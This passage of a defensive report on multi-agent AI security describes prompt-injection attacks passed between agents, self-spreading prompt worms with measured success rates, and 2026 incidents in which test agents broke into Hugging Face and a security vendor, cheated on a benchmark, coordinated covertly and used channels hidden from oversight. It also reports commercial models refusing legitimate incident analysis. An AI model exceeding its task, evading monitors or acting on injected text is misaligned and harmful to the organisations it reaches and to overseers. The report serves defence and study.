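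A safer design would let the triage agent send only an alert number and an action from a short list. Ordinary software would then look up the machine in the original alert, using only fields that an outsider can't write, much as Nguyen's gate does for firewall changes. The software could allow the response agent to isolate an ordinary laptop immediately but send any request involving a server to a person. An attacker might still get a laptop isolated, which is a nuisance but easy to reverse.

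### Hidden turns in a conversation between agents

An attacker who controls one of the agents can reply, ask questions and adjust to the answers, whereas Costello's attacker could only leave a message and wait for an agent to read it. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated one such attack, which it calls "agent session smuggling". The demonstration used Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies communicate.

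In an A2A session, one agent sends a request to another, and both can remember earlier messages. A malicious agent can use this memory to insert extra exchanges before it returns the expected answer. The user usually sees only that answer.

Unit 42 built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before sending the news, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, a description of its tools and its conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The news summary arrived as expected both times.

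Unit 42 reported two demonstrations without success rates and had not seen the attack used in practice. It doesn't consider the attack a flaw in A2A, because any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation could allow it. The risk is lower when one organisation controls all the agents, so the concern for a SOC is greatest when it connects its own agents to another company's, such as an outside threat-intelligence agent.

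Unit 42 recommends comparing each message with the original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts. This might catch a share purchase when the original request was for news. It would probably work less well in a SOC, where a malicious instruction to isolate a machine could fit into a conversation about an intrusion.

### What authentication proves

Agents can authenticate to one another, for example with a cryptographic key or a signed AgentCard, which describes the agent presenting it. These checks stop an outsider from impersonating a trusted agent, but they wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because both agents were genuine.

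| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed AgentCard | Who vouches for the agent and what abilities it claims | Whether someone has since taken it over |
| Key for each agent | The sender holds that agent's key | Whether the sender stole the key |
| Code attestation | The agent is running the expected code | Whether hostile text has misled it |
| Permission check | The agent may take this action | Who wanted the action taken |

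Code attestation, in which an agent proves that nobody has altered its software, would not protect against prompt injection. The injection changes what the model reads and leaves the software as it was, so a misled agent would still pass.

Authentication is still useful because it lets a team trace actions to a particular agent. But the government agencies warn that an attack carried out through a trusted agent leaves logs that look legitimate. To interpret those logs, investigators also need a record of who started the task, what text the first agent read and which agents passed the task on.

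### How the number of links grows

The possible routes for an attack multiply as an organisation adds agents. If each of *n* agents can call every other, the number of directed links is:

n(n − 1)

A triage agent that can call a response agent poses a different risk from a response agent that can call a triage agent, so each direction counts as a separate link. Ten agents can have 90 links, and 50 can have 2,450. Adding one more agent to the 50 allows another 100. With automatic grouping, these links can appear without anyone approving them.

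Most of the links may be harmless. The first to review are those from agents that read outsiders' text to agents with privileged tools. If 20 of the 50 agents read such text and five others have privileged tools, there are 100 of these links. Removing only those 100 wouldn't be enough, because a task could still pass through a third agent. Before any links are removed, there are 4,800 routes with one agent in between.

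Splitting the agents into separate teams works better. Ten teams of five that can't call one another have 200 links in total, 92 per cent fewer than before. But the split has to separate agents that read outsiders' text from agents with privileged tools, because a team that contains both still has the problem Costello found.

Many organisations may not be ready for this work. Most organisations in Cisco's 2026 report on AI security planned to use agents, but only 29 per cent said they were prepared to secure them, according to Help Net Security.

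### Official guidance on controlling delegation

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released the guidance with its partners on 1 May. The guidance recommends that an organisation keep a registry of trusted agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. The comparison would expose forgotten agents, but a list of names doesn't show how the agents are linked. For each agent, the registry should also record which others it can call, whose permissions it uses and whether it reads text from outsiders.

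The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with only the permissions it needs. Separate identities let a system refuse a request from one agent while accepting the same request from another. If agents shared a key, an attacker who stole it could act as any of them.

The guidance limits delegation by separating agents that read, agents that coordinate and agents that act. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. Permission to delegate should expire, and the organisation should record who granted it. In Costello's test, an expiry time alone would have made little difference, because the second agent copied the ticket while the administrator's task was still running. Keeping the two agents on separate teams would have stopped the first from finding the second.

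The agencies want system designers or operators to decide when a privileged action needs a person's approval. If the agent decided, planted text could lead it to treat an action as too minor to need approval. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents. This suggestion is less convincing because those agents may all have read the same false log entry.

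Unit 42 adds that the approval request should appear somewhere the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the screen or a separate notification. Otherwise, a misled agent could describe a harmful action in harmless terms. The request should name the exact action and target. An administrator who asked for a summary of one ticket might then notice that the request is to copy text from another.

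The joint guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out a response agent that can isolate servers. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate published separate advice on agents in cyber defence, which calls for monitoring their actions and having a way to interrupt them. The advice also recommends isolating agents and increasing their autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. A SOC should test its stop control while one agent is working on a task from another, because stopping the triage agent may leave the response agent running.

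## Experiments on how one compromised agent affects the others

Costello's ServiceNow test showed that an outsider's text can pass from one agent to a more powerful one, but not how often this happens. Researchers have measured the frequency on other systems, and some have also tested whether a hostile message can make each agent that receives it forward it to others.

### A subagent that reports a false error

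Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the user's task among subagents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports attacks on three open-source frameworks for building such systems. In the simplest attack, the user asks to see a file that contains a false error message, which says the file can be read only by running it as a program. The subagent that opens the file reports the error, and the orchestrator tells another subagent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

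In the main experiment, the system visited a web page with instructions to download a harmful file. The researchers varied the user's request and the error message, and ran each combination of orchestrator and model 60 times. The table shows how often the attacker's code ran.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
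| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper also gives averages of 45 to 64 per cent for the five orchestrators, but most of these don't match the figures in their rows.

The clearest evidence comes from systems running on GPT-4o, which never opened the same kind of harmful connection when the user asked for it directly. Systems running on the two Gemini models opened one about 40 per cent of the time, so an attacker would have little need to trick them. Three standard injection texts almost never worked on any of the orchestrators.

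Triedman and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits the way agents coordinate. That is plausible, but they didn't test an agent working alone that could both read files and run code, and such an agent might have acted on the same error message. AIOpsDoom targeted single agents, and its false diagnoses still worked far better than standard injections.

### Do models trust other agents more than people?

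In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of getting a model to install malware. The attacker could ask directly, hide the request in a document the agent would retrieve, or use such a document to make one agent pass the command to another. The direct request worked on 17 of 18 models, the retrieved document on 15, and the command from another agent on all 18.

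These totals exaggerate the difference because a model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once across six prompts, each run up to three times. Counting the prompts that worked, instead of the vulnerable models, gives a more useful comparison.

| Source of the command | Models that failed at least once | Prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
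| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Six models complied with more prompts when the request came through another agent than when it was made directly, seven complied with the same number, and five complied with fewer. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 account for most of the overall increase. Llama 4 refused all six direct requests but ran the malware for four of the six when another agent passed on the command.

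Every condition used the same command, but the direct requests and the documents surrounded it with manipulative text, some of it oddly spelled and some telling the model to ignore its existing knowledge. The second agent received only the bare command, and its standing instructions included a statement that other agents would call on it to complete operations. It may have complied because the command came from another agent, or simply because the command looked less suspicious without the manipulative text. Having a user send the bare command directly to an agent with the same standing instructions would have helped to separate these explanations.

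A smaller test produced the opposite pattern. The researchers gave agents running on three of the models a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. Direct requests and hostile documents could make the agents insert an extra command into the tool's input. When the request came through another agent, the receiving agent extracted the computer's address and ignored the rest. But the attack worked on all three models when the tool was a file search that could also run commands.

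### How a statement loses its origin

An orchestrator often receives a subagent's report as plain text that doesn't mark which parts came from an outsider. If an attacker puts a false note in a username field and a subagent summarises the log containing it, the note can reach a response agent as the subagent's own finding.

Warnings can fail to reach the orchestrator in the same way. In several of Triedman and colleagues' runs, a coding subagent recognised the attacker's code as malicious and added warnings to it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the subagent to run the code.

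Protecting each agent separately may not solve this, even with a strong defence such as CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL uses two models. One turns the user's request into a program that sets out every step the agent may take. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools, so an attacker's text can change a value in the program but can't add a step. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each tool use. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents doing everyday office tasks, with comparable task performance.

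In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) put CaMeL on each of three agents running on GPT-5.2, and an attack still succeeded. The user had asked the system to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

1. A database agent fetched the applications, along with an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.
2. The orchestrator had the records summarised by its model without tools, and the instruction survived in the summary.
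3. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Its planning model therefore read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the data out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The first two agents followed their original plans exactly, so checking their steps would have found nothing wrong. The untrusted text became trusted only when it was passed to the third agent.

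### Prompts that copy themselves

An attacker can also include an instruction to pass the text on, so that it spreads from agent to agent. Two projects from 2024 demonstrated this. Morris II spread through a simulated company's email assistants, which stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. Prompt Infection spread through messages between agents and, according to Triedman and colleagues, led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80 per cent of the time.

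Newer experiments use software that people actually run. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of the open-source agent OpenClaw on an isolated network. An infected agent persuaded another to add the attacker's instructions to its own configuration file. The second agent then followed those instructions at every restart and sent them to other agents in shared chat channels.

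The attack completed all three stages (storing the instructions, carrying out the harmful action and passing them on) in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. These rates are based on up to three attempts on each target. On the first attempt alone, Kimi-K2.5's rate was 22 per cent.

The attack spread further through a malicious add-on than through written instructions. When agents recommended the add-on, every victim installed an identical copy, and chains averaged 4.8 transfers out of a possible five. The wording grew weaker when each agent had to write out the instructions itself, and those chains averaged three transfers. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still passed the instructions on, so a defender who looked only for damage could miss those agents.

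A compromised agent can affect others without communicating with them directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants with private memories, whose users exchanged ordinary documents. An assistant that read a poisoned document stored the attacker's goal and put it into documents it wrote later. Across 36 workflows with 3 to 12 assistants, the goal reached 38 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

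The main version of this attack depended on an outside service, which put a fresh copy of the attack into each document that infected assistants sent it. Blocking unapproved outside connections would therefore stop this version. Developing it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers abandoned their search for a version that worked on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar attack that moved between different agent frameworks through stored files, without user action. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has also reported that self-copying injections emerged during the adversarial training of its own models. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

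### How far can an attack spread?

A simple formula from the study of computer worms gives a rough answer:

R = kq

*k* is the number of agents that each compromised agent contacts, and *q* is the chance that each contact produces a new compromised agent that can pass the attack on. R is the average number of new victims per compromised agent. The attack tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

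Suppose *k* is 5. The table follows an attack that starts with one agent, and the totals include that agent.

| Round | New victims if *q* = 0.3 (R = 1.5) | Total | New victims if *q* = 0.1 (R = 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 0.13 | 1.9 |

With *q* at 0.3, an average of about eight agents are compromised after three rounds, while with *q* at 0.1 the average total never exceeds two. Chance matters a lot at the start, so even with R at 1.5, the attack has about a one in three chance of dying out by itself.

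Zhang and colleagues use this formula to estimate an R of 2.0 to 4.2 for AgentWorm. They measured the success rates but assumed that each agent has five contacts per round, so their projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents is much less certain than their trial results. Agents can have far more contacts than that. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that on a forum where every agent reads every post, *k* is the number of agents minus one. With 50 agents, *q* would have to stay below about 2 per cent to keep R under 1.

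The formula leaves out several things that could make the real spread faster or slower:

- **Time.** The table gives each compromised agent one round to infect others. If an agent with an R of 0.5 per round stays compromised for ten rounds and keeps meeting new agents, it will infect about five.
- **Repeated contacts.** Agents may keep contacting the same few colleagues, and the attack eventually runs out of new victims.
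- **Uneven contacts.** An agent whose reports everyone reads can do much more harm than one that rarely shares anything.
- **Shared models.** Agents that run on one model tend to fail together, so their chances aren't independent.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured several of these effects in larger simulations with 30 assistants. Assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, but this average (R) fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of the new infections. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have read the document again.

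### Reducing contacts and finding carriers

Splitting agents into separate teams reduces *k* without requiring any model to recognise an attack, but it can also prevent useful cooperation. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can make the agents worse at working together.

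A less disruptive option is to check the documents that most agents read, since a few of them may account for most of the spread. A team can also check what agents store. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. An attacker could also try to write text that evades the classifier.

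Removing the original source of an attack isn't enough if the agents it infected are still active. *INFA-Guard* (2026) found that when a defence left infected agents in place, attack success rose by 11 per cent for attacks on memory and 30 per cent for attacks on tools. Incident responders should therefore trace every agent and stored file that received the hostile text.

### Labels that survive between agents

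To prevent boundary laundering, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL, which splits each request one agent sends another into trusted instructions and values taken from tools, such as the summary of job applications. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions. The values keep their labels when they move to the next agent, and the software rejects any request that puts a tool's output in the instructions.

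The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. They measured the drop in the percentage of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, a separate set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. The table shows the average results.

| Defence | Attack success | Cost, all five models | Cost, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
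| None | 12.9% | none | none |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | about 14 points |

Most of the drop in completed tasks comes from using CaMeL at all, and making it work between agents adds little to it. Even so, a system running on one of the two strongest models would complete about 14 fewer tasks out of every 100. These results exclude 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written.

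Attack success rates varied widely between models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. On these results, a team that added the defence to GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with no measurable gain in security. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt beat every leading model tested.

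CaMeL could fail more often in a SOC. Most of the failures happened because CaMeL has to write its plan before it sees any data. An investigator usually chooses the next search after seeing the results of the last one, and Google's triage agent works this way too. A plan can include alternatives for different results, but it can't easily cover every result an investigation might produce.

CaMeL also doesn't stop false evidence, such as a fake maintenance note, from affecting a decision that is already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their security guarantee does not rule it out. The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single agent above it. Extending it to agents that share a memory or talk freely as equals would require further work.

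### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Permissions mainly limit the damage from each compromised agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. One attack hid a forged approval in a document the system retrieved. The researchers found that authorisation checks outside the models could contain the attack even after a model had accepted false information. Adding a monitoring layer reduced the rate of false alarms about hijacked agents from 49 to 7 per cent.

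Permissions should also cover agents that other agents create. *When Child Inherits* (2026) studies how an injection spreads when an agent starts new subagents, and proposes a registry that specifies which resources each role may use. A subagent created to read one log could then do so without inheriting its parent's right to block addresses.

Some restrictions also reduce *q*. AgentWorm needs to change its victim's configuration file, and OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. Almost none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined used the controls that would have broken the cycle. The results with the two restricted tools show that limiting an agent to a few tools isn't enough if one of them can run other programs.

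### Are these systems like a SOC?

None of these experiments tested a working multi-agent SOC, and no published study appears to have done so. Triedman and colleagues attacked general-purpose assistants, and Lupinacci and colleagues built a simple two-agent system with deliberately minimal security instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) used six agents, including one for compliance, in a design meant to represent business systems, but the agents analysed financial documents. The paper also refined its attacks and reported only the highest success rate among three older models. FORGE, which Peters-Gill and colleagues cite as an example of a multi-agent system, is closer to security work. Its five agents assess vulnerabilities, exploit them and write detection rules, but FORGE is a tool for doing this work, not a study of what happens when an agent is compromised.

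A SOC may have only a few agents in a fixed order, such as one for triage, one for investigation and one for response. A self-copying message would soon run out of agents to infect, so R is a poor measure of the danger. One false report could be enough to make the response agent isolate the wrong server.

Shared memory would make a SOC more vulnerable to text that spreads between agents. CrowdStrike's specialised agents share one memory, so a false statement stored there could reach all of them at once unless the product labels or filters what it stores. It isn't clear from CrowdStrike's public description whether it does. A customer could test this by planting a harmless instruction in a log, such as a request to include a certain word in every report, and checking which agents' reports contain the word.

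## Test agents that reached a model hub and a security vendor

Most experiments on compromised agents have used simulations or isolated networks, but in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing on hacking exercises attacked real companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model hub where developers share models and datasets. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package and used it to get into a security company's systems. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a service inside their test environment, while Anthropic's environment was already connected because of a configuration error.

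### From a public dataset to Hugging Face's own systems

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to its technical report, the intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, more heavily, an unreleased research model. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

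Accounts differ on what the agents wanted at Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that they were trying to steal the test solutions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. METR's explanation has better support because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions.

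Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of those actions. The table combines the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* with events from OpenAI's report.

| Date | Actions | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Took over another company's rented cloud machine and used it as a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset |
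| 11 July | 7,677 | Ran commands on Hugging Face's production machines |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reached more of its clusters (groups of connected machines) and copied private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Changed a private code repository before losing access |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

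The dataset workers were exposed because they have to open files that anyone can upload. One malicious dataset made a worker leak its credentials, and another made workers run the agents' commands. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run.

### Did the agents alter any hosted models?

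An attacker who replaced a popular model on the hub with a backdoored copy could reach every organisation that downloaded it. No published evidence shows that OpenAI's agents did this.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). It also says the company verified that its own packages and software images were clean, but doesn't explain how. The company published a technical timeline on 27 July which, according to Schneier, states that the agents accessed five datasets related to benchmarks and no other customer content. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the underlying findings: no unauthorised code changes or altered build workflows, no malicious package or image distributed to users, and no writes to the company's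 database from the machines Hugging Face examined.

The agents came closest to altering Hugging Face's software on 13 July, when they changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. This triggered an automated build, but the change never reached a release or a production system.

These findings are reassuring, but they cover only what investigators examined. The 14 tokens also gave the agents write access to users' accounts, and a change made with a stolen token can look like the owner's work. A stronger check would compare the hash of each file in those accounts with that of a copy from before the intrusion. Hugging Face didn't say in its first disclosure whether it had made this comparison.

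The agents uploaded their own datasets to Hugging Face and used public dataset repositories there to pass commands and store stolen files. In one case, they encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and put the parts in a public repository. Nobody has reported a change to the models or data that other people rely on.

Inside OpenAI, the agents tampered with a shared software cache. They got it to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one, so a machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine received the agents' image.

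A security team that downloads models can guard against a later swap by keeping a copy of the version it tested, along with its hash.

### Hosted models blocked the investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the kind of AI triage that many attacks on security tools try to mislead. Its system uses a language model to sort security telemetry, and several related signals together revealed the compromise. The company doesn't name the model or say how quickly anyone responded. The intrusion was busiest on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the original response may have been slower.

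Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis required sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The attackers were not blocked in this way because OpenAI had turned those safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

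Malware authors have tried to provoke such refusals, but at Hugging Face ordinary evidence of an attack was enough to trigger them. The disclosure doesn't name the providers or give the number of requests they blocked, so other services might have accepted the same requests.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The advice is sensible, though the company benefits from it because it distributes open-weight models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns teams not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. A team should also download the model in advance, since the hub could be unavailable during an incident like this one, and test it on logs that contain planted text.

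### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI took longer to notice its own agents' part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that service. OpenAI rebuilt it, and hacking evaluations resumed two days later.

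An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

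OpenAI shut down the evaluation, removed the shared service from the agents' environment and stopped using the research model on 25 July. High-risk or untrusted code from models must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also expanding a monitor that examines models' reasoning and actions, and alerts staff at any hour to the most severe cases. OpenAI says the current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but it made this judgement in hindsight.

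### The package that ran on a security scanner

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. The case most relevant to security tools involved Mythos 5.

The exercise included a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI so that the company's computers would install it. Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. Early in the run, the model noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if this was the real internet, but it then reasoned that everything it could see was part of the exercise.

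PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't name the company or give the date of the upload.

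Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and on 27 July notified the organisations affected by the three incidents. It was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic says it will monitor its evaluations more closely and check its vendors more rigorously.

Waiting three days before installing a new release, as PyPI recommends, would have kept this package off an ordinary developer's computer. A scanner can't wait, because it has to examine new packages before other people can safely install them, so its operators should assume it will run malware. In the Trivy compromise, attackers made a scanner malicious, whereas this scanner ran malware as part of its normal work. Both scanners could reach credentials that should have been kept away from untrusted code.

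### How to isolate a scanner

Installing a Python package can run code that its author wrote. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which defeats the purpose of scanning them. A scanner that has to run unknown packages would be safer if it divided the work as follows:

1. A download service fetches the package and records its hash, but doesn't install it. This service can hold any key needed for downloading.
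2. The service passes the file to a disposable virtual machine that has no credentials and no connection to the company's network.
3. The package runs inside the virtual machine. If it tries to contact the internet, it reaches a simulated server that records the attempt.
4. A monitor outside the virtual machine records what the package does and sends the results to the company's database in a fixed format.
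5. The system destroys the virtual machine and starts a new one for the next package.

The virtual machine must also be unable to request credentials. Many cloud machines can get temporary keys from the cloud provider, even if no password is stored on them. OpenAI's agents obtained such keys from Hugging Face's dataset workers. Short-lived keys would give little protection, since Mythos 5 could have used them straight away.

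The team can put fake credentials in the virtual machine to see whether a package steals them. These credentials should not give access to anything, and should trigger an alarm if anyone tries to use them.

A simulated internet could make some malware look harmless, because it does nothing until it reaches its real server. For these cases, the team could allow limited internet access from a separate, otherwise empty cloud account. The separate account would also limit the damage if malware broke out of the virtual machine. Hugging Face's dataset workers need similar isolation because they also process files from strangers.

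### About 1,200 agents on one message board

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

One agent found working Hugging Face tokens and posted them to the board, where all the others could use them without repeating the search. The next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server disclose data. After another agent reproduced this and posted the method to the board, hundreds of agents switched from other projects to the attack.

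A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a useful credential. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1200 ≈ 70%

A shared channel would let all 1,200 agents use a credential, not just the one that obtained it. The chance that at least one agent succeeds may be lower than if they searched independently, because copies of one model tend to search in similar ways.

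Agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing their task, because the results would help the others. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began soon took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than about 6 per cent ever used the board. One agent on the board considered the attack malicious and declined to join, according to a passage quoted on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

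The high participation rate can't be confidently attributed to the agents sharing a model, because they also shared a task and a channel, more than one model was involved, and there was no comparison group of agents from different companies. The spread calculation used for self-copying prompts doesn't fit this case well, because many agents found the board themselves while looking for help.

METR's percentages are approximate. METR analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts using AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

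OpenAI predicts that criminals will use groups of agents like these. The incident makes this more plausible, but no outside attacker directed the agents, and the main model was never available to the public. A criminal group would need a similarly capable model without effective safeguards and enough computing power to run hundreds of long-lived copies.

The incident is also a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and collaborate, and found that agents had learned during training to use improvised channels. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software for coding agents could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1 per cent of the rate with the simpler research setup.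 No outside group appears to have confirmed this result.

A SOC that runs many copies of one agent can check for unintended channels between them. OpenAI's agents left each other messages in a service meant for installing software. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and took away the agents' shared credential, they found within days another way to leave messages there. A team should list every service that more than one agent can write to, including caches and ticket systems, and give each agent a separate space wherever the agents don't need to cooperate.
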